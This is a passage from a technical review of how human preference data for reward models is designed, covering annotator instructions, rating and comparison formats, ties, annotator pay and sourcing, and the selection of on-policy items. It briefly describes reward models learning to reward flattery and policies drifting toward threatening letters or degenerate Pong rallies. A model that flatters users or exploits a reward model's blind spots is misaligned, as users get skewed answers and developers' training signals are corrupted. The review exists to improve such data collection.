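Coyne finds small conflicts of purpose in published projects, but the cases are debatable. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, yet they tested whether candidates could recognise sensitive speech, which Coyne reads as a search for independent evidence. However, they scored that test against their own labels, which fits the aim of using annotators to extend their own judgment. Coyne also objects that Anthropic made annotators' judgment less independent by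 discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel. In their account of recruitment, Anthropic's Bai and colleagues say they used the channel to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

Vague instructions are probably a more common fault. OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm to apply. One annotator could answer for the company and another for the public, and Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains low agreement between annotators. Annotators may not notice the confusion. About half of InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators answered a survey, and all who did said the instructions made their task clear. Yet the project's annotators agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement must come from outputs that were close in quality, so the figures do not show how much the wording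 contributed.

Developers can also mislead people about their data. A company might claim that the public chose its model's behaviour when it had selected annotators for their agreement with its staff. This would shift responsibility for bad outputs onto people who had little say in them.

### Separate dimensions, separate annotators

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and giving each its own annotators, question and checks. The company's taste can settle matters of style. Judging factual accuracy requires people who know the subject, and judging offensiveness requires a sample of the community. For political disputes, such as whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US election, Coyne recommends relying on authority.

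DeepMind had already tried something similar with a dialogue agent called Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked annotators which reply they preferred and, in a separate task, whether a reply broke a particular rule. The 23 rules included bans on insults, stereotypes and attacks on people's identity, so an annotator judging the birthday joke would have had a more specific question than "is this harmful?". Separate reward models learned the preferences and the rules. After rescaling the scores so that they were comparable, the researchers combined them roughly as follows:

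reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

Averaging the rule scores makes each rule count for less as the list grows. With 20 rules, a change in one rule's score has a twentieth of the effect of an equal change in the preference score. The formula sets this weight, not the annotators. Coyne accepts that somebody must set such weights and suggests asking whether extension, evidence or authority should govern that decision too. This repeats the question of whose judgment to use without answering it, though a public panel could settle a few weights more easily than thousands of comparisons.

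Fixed weights also assume that dimensions do not interact. In the deposit example, a clear letter with a wrong deadline may do more damage than a muddled one with the same mistake, because the tenant is more likely to send it, yet fixed weights would give the clear letter a higher score. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave 16 annotators four dimensions for judging long reports but deliberately no weights, because the designers wanted to learn how people trade the dimensions off on different questions. An overall comparison can capture such trade-offs, so it is worth keeping alongside the separate ratings.

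Separate groups of annotators are also expensive. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate that measuring the spread of opinion on one item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of people. Asking 100 people about each of InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts would take 3.3 million judgments. A cheaper approach is to consult a representative sample on a few disputed questions and write its answers into the instructions for the other annotators. Similarly, in collective constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, a representative group of people chooses the principles, but a language model applies them in place of the annotators.

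### How much instructions change the answers

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on 60 people, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 received different guidance:

| Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
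| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The short definition did not help, as people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal opinion. Annotators with detailed guidelines nearly always agreed.

Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. In this experiment, people mostly followed the instructions once these were detailed enough. Their agreement shows that they applied one view of hate speech consistently, not that the guidelines were right about it. Extension requires this consistency, but it would invalidate the results of a survey of what people think.

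### The same two replies under different guidelines

Several developers have published enough of their guidelines to compare. The tenant's question is a useful test of them. One reply is short and recommends a lawyer, and the other is a draft letter that gets a deadline wrong. The last column is an inference from the published instructions.

| Guidelines | Relevant instruction | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
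| Ouyang and colleagues, training data | Put helpfulness to the user first | The letter is better |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Put truthfulness and harmlessness first, especially on legal advice | The short reply is better |
| Bai and colleagues | Choose the more helpful and honest reply, using your own judgment | Probably the letter, as few annotators would check the deadline |
| Glaese and colleagues | Choose the reply you prefer; separately, mark specific legal advice as a broken rule | The letter may win the comparison but breaks a rule |
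| Wang and colleagues | Skip requests for legal advice | None |

Annotators could therefore follow their instructions perfectly and still produce datasets that contradict each other. A reader who knew only that all four projects collected judgments of helpful or good replies could not tell that this might happen.

The final InstructGPT guidelines have the most explicit rule for conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness or harmlessness. Annotators may prefer the less truthful or less harmless output only if it is much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harmlessness is slight, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. If two outputs are about equally helpful but go wrong in different ways, annotators ask which is more likely to harm the user. In borderline cases, they consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

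Wang and colleagues avoid many of these conflicts in HelpSteer3-Preference by excluding requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. "Helpful" therefore has a narrower meaning in their dataset, and a reward model trained on it learns little directly about weighing help against harm. Annotators rate each response on five qualities, then rank the pair by overall helpfulness, correctness and clarity, in that order. They should judge errors by their effect rather than their number, so an answer that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets only the winner wrong.

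Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to consider length only when two responses were otherwise equal, and then to slightly prefer the shorter one. Because the scale has no tie option, this rule adds a small preference for brevity to the data, which a later analyst could easily mistake for the annotators' own taste.

In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, annotators score each response against written criteria and use their overall preference only to separate responses with equal scores. The guidelines also include criteria for different types of prompt. *Omni-Reward* (2025) goes further and attaches a written criterion to each item, so what counts as better can change from one comparison to the next. This removes some ambiguity but adds another source of error. The project discarded 23% of its items because the criteria were invalid, then a further 15% because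 its three annotators disagreed.

### Examples, rules and shortcuts

Examples can clarify what definitions leave unclear. The InstructGPT guidelines, for instance, illustrate sensitivity to an international audience by noting that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Task instructions often lack such clarity. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) shows online tasks in which some answer categories have neither a definition nor an example, or the instructions do not match the question.

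Examples can also anchor annotators, who may copy an incidental feature instead of the principle behind it. If every example answer in the guidelines is a numbered list, annotators may start to favour numbered lists. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues compared whole sets of guidelines, so it does not show how large this effect is or how much of the improvement came from examples. A direct test would give two groups the same definitions with different examples and compare their labels on new items. Until then, designers should at least vary the length, format and subject of their examples.

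It would also help to know which instruction an annotator had in mind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects usually lose this information and proposes recording it with each label. If two people disagreed about the tenant's letter, the record could show whether one of them had overlooked the error in the deadline or whether both had seen it and weighed it differently. Better training might prevent the oversight, but the designers would have to decide how to handle a difference in weighting.

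Designers often give experts less guidance, assuming that experts know what matters and that the reward model will learn it from their choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that experts also take shortcuts when they judge citations, even in academic work. It recommends explicit criteria for citations, or tools that show annotators the passage behind each citation.

### Where annotators come from

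Crowd workers pick up small tasks on open marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk. They work fast and supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data in 2022. Bai and colleagues used workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification, because the general and international pools seemed to produce worse data. They based this judgment on spot checks and made no systematic comparison.

Contractors work on a project for longer, hired either directly or through a labelling company. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions through Scale AI and a company called Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. A large workforce is not necessarily representative. About 85% of the annotators for general questions were in the United States,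 Britain or Canada. The InstructGPT annotators who answered the survey were most often Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about nine in ten had a university degree. These imbalances matter less under extension, but neither group could represent the general public.

The choice of supplier may affect the answers too. Scale's annotators mostly gave clear preferences of 2 points on Wang and colleagues' −3 to +3 rating range, while Translated's mostly gave scores near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. But Translated handled the multilingual items, whose prompts were older and possibly easier, so the responses may have been closer in quality. Giving both companies a shared batch of items would show whether the supplier made the difference.

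Volunteers are the least studied source. Open Assistant, a public dataset from 2023, relied on them and covered several languages when most similar datasets were only in English. Wang and colleagues rate its quality as poor, which they attribute to limited checks, though they are comparing it with their own dataset. Volunteers choose to take part, so they're unlikely to be representative. A project that treats their answers as authoritative would have to correct for this.

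### Pay and working conditions

Nobody seems to have measured how pay affects preference data. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study of how annotators' motivation affects the quality of their labels. Research on other kinds of work suggests that people perform better when they care about the task itself, which would favour volunteers and researchers over crowd workers. The nearest evidence they cite from reinforcement learning is that participants who could advise an agent on what to do gave more and better feedback, and stayed longer, than those who could only evaluate it.

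How workers are paid affects their incentives. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so a person who checks a fact earns less per hour than one who guesses. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Payment by the task also meant that workers earned less per hour when a model responded slowly. Anthropic raised its rates after workers pointed out that its best-of-N models were slower.

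Published information about pay is sparse. Translated guarantees at least the local minimum wage, and Scale adjusts its rates for expertise and the regional cost of living, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for either. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators surveyed, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral. Mechanical Turk workers have their own ratings site, TurkerView, where the description of the lowest pay grade also mentions frustrating work and inadequate instructions. When workers are paid by the task, unclear instructions reduce their hourly earnings because working out what the requester wants takes unpaid time.

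Low pay for each task also tempts annotators to let a chatbot do the work. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to use search engines but not language models, and both suppliers took measures to enforce the ban. A developer whose supplier fails to do this may pay human rates for AI labels without knowing which model's biases they contain.

Some tasks can harm the people who do them. Glaese and colleagues began with strict limits on how many examples of each kind of harmful language they collected and how often annotators saw certain kinds. They raised the limits only if annotators reported no effects on their wellbeing. They collected only 284 ratings for the rule against sexual aggression, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming to have feelings, partly because of these limits and partly because they targeted the more harmful rules later in the project.

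## Choosing the form of the question: ratings, comparisons and acceptability

After deciding whom to ask and what to tell them, designers choose what kind of answer to collect. Suppose a model writes four replies to the tenant who wants a deposit back. Reply A is a good draft letter, B is the same letter with a wrong deadline, C is brief advice to see a lawyer, and D is about choosing curtains. The table shows how one annotator might answer in each of the main formats.

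| Format | One annotator's answer | What a reward model can learn | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 7 | A 6, B 4, C 4, D 1 | A target score for each reply | Any small preference between B and C |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | A 84, B 52, C 55, D 3 | A finer target score | Whether the gap between 52 and 55 means anything |
| Acceptable or not | A and C yes, B and D no | Which replies meet a minimum standard | Which acceptable reply is better |
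| Forced comparison | A over B | A should score higher than B | How much better A is, and whether either is good |
| Comparison with a tie option | B and C equal | B and C should score about the same | Whether either is good |
| Graded comparison | A much better than D | A should score higher than D, by a wide margin | Whether either is good |
| Full ranking | A, C, B, D | The direction of all six pairs | The size of the gaps, and whether any reply is good |
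| Best and worst | Best A, worst D | The direction of five of the six pairs | The order of B and C |

### Judging one output at a time

To give a rating, an annotator reads one output and picks a number. The reward model then usually learns to predict that number:

loss = (predicted rating − annotator's rating)²

Scores from such a model have a fixed meaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, and its predictions mostly stayed in that range. A developer could use it to discard every answer that scores below 3. Their best Bradley-Terry model's scores had no such fixed meaning and ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test.

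The main weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. One reviewer gives five stars to anything that isn't bad, while another saves them for products that exceed expectations. Some people also favour one part of the scale, such as the middle. When many outputs get the same high rating, the reward model can't learn which is best.

A slider lets annotators pick a point between two labels, but its starting position can influence where they leave it. A visual analogue scale avoids this by giving them a blank line to click on. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested both against a seven-point scale. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, with ten answers per review in each format. On a reliability measure where 1 is perfect, the slider and the seven-point scale both scored 0.74 and the blank line scored 0.64. The slider and the seven-point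 scale also matched the reviewers' own star ratings equally well. Neither finer scale was measurably more reliable than the seven-point scale, at least for a question as simple as whether a reviewer liked a product. Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of rating scale can also change how the trained model behaves.

The simplest rating is a yes-or-no judgment, such as "acceptable" or a thumbs-up. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, show how to combine ratings with comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary output that sits exactly at the annotators' standard. For yes-or-no answers, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula with the standard in place of the second output:

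P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − standard)))

The model learns the standard from the data along with the scores, so both kinds of answer can train the same reward model.

### Comparing two outputs

Comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale. Most published studies favour them over ratings, and Fageot and colleagues knew of only one that argued the opposite. However, annotators have to read two outputs and keep both in mind. With long texts or videos, reading or watching takes most of the time, so someone who has already gone through both outputs can add a rating or a comparison in little extra time.

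The most serious loss with plain comparisons is that they don't record how much each choice matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that slightly improves two unrelated answers. Plain comparisons record one win for the first model and two for the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the winners can always find the model the developer would prefer.

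The Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem, because it infers the size of a gap from how often people choose each answer. Nearly everyone would choose the answer without the medical error, but nearly everyone would also choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, so both gaps would look equally large. Most datasets also have only one judgment per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

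Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such amounts and trained on them directly:

loss = (score of better answer − score of worse answer − amount)²

One annotator put a high value, 6.34, on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full explanation of data structures. A more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13. The annotators estimated that naming an amount added 6–10% to the time per item. The trained models did better on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judges chat models.

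People differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, which makes their amounts hard to compare. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This puts annotators on a common scale but also hides any real difference in how much they care.

### Ties and "can't tell"

Designers who allow ties can keep them in training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two older formulas for this purpose. The one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 adds a number ν to the Bradley-Terry model:

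P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + ν × e^(−d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred to B) − P(B preferred to A)

Here d is again the difference between the scores. When ν is 1, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The paper sets ν to 3, so two equally good outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A scores 3 points higher than B, A wins 87% of the time, B wins 2% and 11% are ties. Because ties are more likely when the scores are closer, training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

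*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that a similar method improved preference models, but it had no dataset in which people had marked ties. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for any particular way of letting annotators mark ties.

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference so that annotators would look harder for differences. The preferences of several annotators still averaged to zero for 22% of items, because forcing a choice turned many possible ties into disagreements between annotators. With only one annotator per pair, these items would have looked like ordinary preferences.

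It helps to give annotators separate buttons for "equally good", "can't tell" and "neither is acceptable". Someone who doesn't know the law can't tell which of two drafts of a tenant's letter gives the right deadline. If they have to click "equally good", the reward model learns that the draft with the right deadline is no better than the one with the wrong deadline. Discarding "can't tell" answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this. A "neither is acceptable" answer should count against both outputs.

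Comparisons can also cover answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. Mixing prompts gives pairs that differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly. In the paper's mathematical model of an annotator, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. Real annotators may find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a letter to a landlord and a sonnet.

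### Ranking several outputs, or picking the best and worst

A full ranking is an efficient way to get many comparisons from one prompt, as InstructGPT showed. But it doesn't record how much better one response is than another, so a near-tie between first and second place looks the same as a large gap.

Best-and-worst questions require less sorting. With four outputs, the best one beats the other three and the worst one loses to the other three, which settles five of the six pairs. If each output appears in several sets, designers can calculate a score for it:

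score = share of sets where it was best − share of sets where it was worst

An output that was best in three of eight sets and worst in one would score 0.25. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 such questions to measure the intensity of praise in sentences written by language models.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, tested the method by having annotators judge how positive or negative short terms were. For 1,000 terms, 3,000 best-and-worst questions gave scores as reliable as 10,000 ratings. But Han and colleagues cite an estimate that such questions take about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. If that ratio applied here, the 3,000 questions would take as long as 13,500 ratings, which is longer than the 10,000 ratings would take. Annotators judging long replies would also have to read four of them before answering each question.

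### Do ratings and comparisons give the same result?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early test of whether the question format changes the labels. They generated responses to a range of instructions with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and selected 500 pairs for people to judge. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs and could call them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three of them. GPT-3.5 also judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats.

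The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the response with the higher rating as the winner. They then checked whether this matched the direct comparison:

| Result for the pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

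The paper's introduction gives the disagreement as 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables swap the two figures. Either way, most of the disagreement comes from ties. The two formats produced opposite winners for only about one pair in seven, but that is still a third of the human cases in which both formats produced a winner.

Some of the ties occur because the seven-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. Two responses can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better. People also marked 31% of pairs as ties in the direct comparisons, even though the interface included an instruction to use that option sparingly.

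Different people answered in each format, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement the format caused. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's comparisons with the combined verdict of three others, and agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. A verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's answer, so the format may still have had an effect, but probably a much smaller one than the 59% figure suggests.

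Seeing responses together may also affect how annotators rate them. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings on the same seven-point scale with both responses in view, and these disagreed with the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Again, some of the disagreement could be ordinary variation in ratings.

The annotators' explanations help show how the format can matter. One instruction asked for a short fill-in-the-blank question about two people and the word "peeling". One response was a brief question without a blank, and the other was a long story that gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one of them called the short question "kind of boring in comparison". People who rated each response on its own checked it against the instruction, and gave the short question a 4 and the story a 2. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency,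 with raters favouring dense responses and people making comparisons favouring accuracy. A few examples can't establish which tendency is more common.

### Each format can favour its own model

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. On 553 new instructions, human annotators judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised the share of wins above plain Alpaca-7B's.

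| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The comparison-trained model had a clear lead when people compared responses, but the rating-trained model was ahead by only 0.7 points when they rated them, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. The human results therefore support the claim that each format favours its own model, but only in the case of comparisons.

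The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In a repeat with a different reward model, the rating-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when judged by comparisons. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the difference isn't solely due to using two loss functions. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models may have learned its tendencies in each format, which might not match people's.

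A developer who collects comparisons and then tests the policy only with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement. Testing with ratings as well would reveal gains that depend on the format.

### Matched data for both kinds of reward model

HelpSteer2-Preference is a better test of whether ratings or comparisons train the better reward model, because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. Three to five people rated both responses in each pair from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two on the scale that HelpSteer3-Preference later used.

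Ratings and preferences agreed much more closely than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. However, annotators compared the two responses just after rating them, and may have tried to be consistent. The comparison still added information, because annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings.

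Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 items that test whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
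| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on comparisons alone differ by 0.3 points, too little to favour either format. The method of using preference strength made a larger difference. Whereas a margin like Llama 2's requires a wider gap in scores for a stronger preference, a weight m makes the pair count for more:

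loss = −m × ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

A "much better" pair has a weight of 3, so it has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. This change raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. Meta's disappointing results with margins may therefore be due more to the margins themselves than to any lack of value in asking how strong a preference is.

Training on ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7, and a further adjustment to the model's parameters raised this to 94.1. The gain over ratings alone is modest and comes from one dataset and one benchmark, but it suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. Wang and colleagues also tried to build comparison data by subtracting one rating from the other, but early experiments gave poor results. They recommend collecting each kind of answer in the form that training will use.

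Written reasons were less useful for training. Models that learned to write a justification before choosing a response scored at most 88.4, while a similar model that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. The dataset had only about 6,800 training pairs, and annotators wrote in whatever form they liked, so more structured reasons might do better. People can still use the reasons to check the data or understand a disputed label.

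### Mixing ratings and comparisons

If each format adds something, designers need to know how to divide a fixed budget between them. So far, the answers come from simulations. Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items with known scores and found that a mixture was no better than comparisons alone when both kinds of question cost the same and items were picked at random.

Combining ratings and comparisons helped when comparisons cost more than ratings, getting the top items right mattered most, and early ratings determined which items to compare. Ratings quickly ruled out poor items, and comparisons then separated the good ones. In one set-up, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, the match with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget.

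*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that chooses one question at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of every item's quality, then calculates which items might be on the wrong side of the cutoff and how serious each mistake would be. It next chooses the rating or comparison that should reduce the expected loss from these mistakes the most for its price. Near the end of the budget, it switches to questions that could immediately improve the final selection.

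In the simulations, thumbs-up ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85% of the time. The budget was equal to four ratings per item. Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the selected items fell short of the true best ones:

- With ratings alone, the shortfall was between 1.3 and 16 times as large as with the adaptive mixture.
- Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating.
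- When the cost rose to three times that of a rating, the shortfall grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture.

Spending half the budget on ratings and then switching to comparisons was often nearly as good as the adaptive method, though the adaptive method did better in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%. A project could therefore get much of the benefit without special software, but it should first measure how long its annotators take to answer each kind of question, because the value of mixing them depends on their relative times.

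Neither simulation trains a reward model. Goldberger and Rudi's method finds the best few items in a fixed pool, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged. A reward model also has to identify bad outputs, which an algorithm focused on the top items will mostly drop after a few ratings. The results apply more directly to choosing the best responses from a large batch, such as examples for a model to imitate.

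### When several answers are acceptable

A forced comparison always produces a winner, even if the annotator finds both outputs acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Malaysia, where even the date of independence can have two reasonable answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If annotators have to choose one date, a reward model may learn to treat the other as a mistake.

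The researchers collected topics from Malaysian websites and podcasts and used them to write prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants then marked each response as acceptable or not and explained why. They could accept all three responses or none. The final data contained 963 judgments from 20 participants on 107 prompts.

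For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses a "hidden consensus" that a system would lose if it kept only the most popular response. For example, one prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted practical advice about office life, and two of them also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication.

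The 79% is less impressive than it sounds because the threshold was easy to meet. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of "acceptable", a response would have won at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses, almost exactly what the study found. When all three participants had to agree, the figure fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% for independent draws. The counts therefore show that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but provide little evidence that the accepted responses reflect distinct cultural views. The study has to rely on the written explanations for that.

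The study also reports that the first response in each set appears dominant when only one winner counts, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the others. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so tie-breaking may have created much of this lead. The second response received more approvals overall, 220 against 212.

A more robust result is that participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden. We don't know whether they liked the accepted responses equally, because nobody asked which one they preferred. A reward model wouldn't necessarily reject the runner-up, since it can give two responses similar scores if it trains on individual votes that are evenly split. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they present the study as a test of the question format and the vote-counting, not as an estimate of Malaysian opinion.

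### Which format suits which task

Graded comparisons are a sensible default for training a policy on open-ended requests. They do as well as ratings in the best available test, don't require a shared scale and record some of the difference between a minor improvement and a major one. A few broad grades may be too coarse if errors vary greatly in importance, as in medical advice. In that case, asking annotators how much an improvement is worth is a promising but less tested alternative.

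Ratings or acceptability judgments are better for decisions about a single output, such as whether to show it to a user or keep it in a training set. A comparison can't support these decisions, because the better of two answers may still be unacceptable. Acceptability judgments also suit contested questions with several reasonable answers, provided that enough people judge each response. With only three annotators, a response can appear to have broad support when those three may just be lenient.

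Rating everything briefly and then comparing the leading candidates is a sensible way to find the best few outputs in a large pool. Best-and-worst questions are most useful for judging short texts on a single quality, such as how strong their praise is. Comparisons are quick for short video clips of robot behaviour, and a "can't tell" button keeps annotators from guessing when neither clip shows enough to judge.

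When annotators have to read two long replies, answering a few more questions takes little extra time, so designers can ask whether each reply is acceptable and then which is better and by how much. A pilot should vary the order of the questions, because people who have just called a reply unacceptable are unlikely to prefer it.

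## Selecting items, designing the screen and running the sessions

Two projects can ask the same people the same question and still collect different preference data. Annotators' answers depend on which outputs they see and how the screen is laid out, and may change as they gain practice or get tired.

### Where the prompts come from

Prompts determine which subjects the reward model learns about, and they can change which model looks best. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,900 people compare seven speech generators in ten Indian languages. They took sentences from everyday uses and added awkward ones, such as tongue twisters and extreme repetitions. The system that came fifth overall came first on these "stress test" sentences.

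Writing prompts is now one of the main uses of paid human work in training, according to Lambert. Whether the prompt writer should also judge the replies is an open question. Someone who asks a leading question may prefer the reply that agrees with them, and the reward model would then learn to reward flattery. But separating the two jobs makes live conversations impractical, because somebody has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue. One compromise is to let the writer choose which reply continues the conversation and have a second person label the saved replies later.

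### Outputs from the current policy

On-policy data are comparisons of the policy's own outputs. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means outputs from the latest version of the policy. Lambert explains that people use it more loosely for preference data, to include outputs from an earlier version or a closely related model.

Fresh outputs matter because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Suppose annotators compared letters to landlords written by an older model that never threatened legal action. If the new policy starts threatening to sue, the reward model's training data will contain no judgments of such letters. It may score them highly by chance, and training the policy would then reinforce the threats.

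The Pong agent learned to play endless rallies when all its labels came from the start of training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies suggesting that learning from fresh outputs often beats learning from a fixed set. Lambert considers on-policy data necessary but says the need is not well documented. Reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of collection, but later rounds also bring more data and more practised annotators, so the reports don't isolate the effect of fresh outputs. The experiment Lambert cites also provides only indirect evidence. It found that reward models helped less if they were built from a different starting model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

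Collecting feedback throughout training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate a batch of outputs from the current model before a round of training and mix the resulting comparisons with existing data. This may also make training more stable. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns, citing earlier work, that relying too much on data from the model being trained (on-policy data) can cause a large drop in performance.

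### Choosing which pairs to label

Eight replies to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and a project may be able to afford labels for only one or two. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs. The Bradley-Terry model supports this. If p is the chance that an annotator prefers the first output, the information that one answer gives about the score difference is:

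information = p × (1 − p)

This is highest when p is 50%. However, near-ties are also the hardest pairs to judge, and small biases affect them most. The last column below shows what happens if annotators overrate the better output by 0.4 points, perhaps because it is longer.

| True score difference | Chance that the better output wins | Information in one answer | Chance with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
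| 0 (either output) | 50% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 97% |

One answer about a near-tie is more useful than five answers about a pair 3 points apart, if the annotator is unbiased and takes no longer to answer. A project that selects near-ties therefore has more reason to worry about screen design and tired annotators.

A better rule is to select pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain but a person could easily choose. For example, the reward model may not have learned to penalize a letter that names the wrong landlord, a mistake any annotator would notice. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a robotics study by Bıyık and colleagues in which a rule based on expected information gain produced easier questions than an older selection method.

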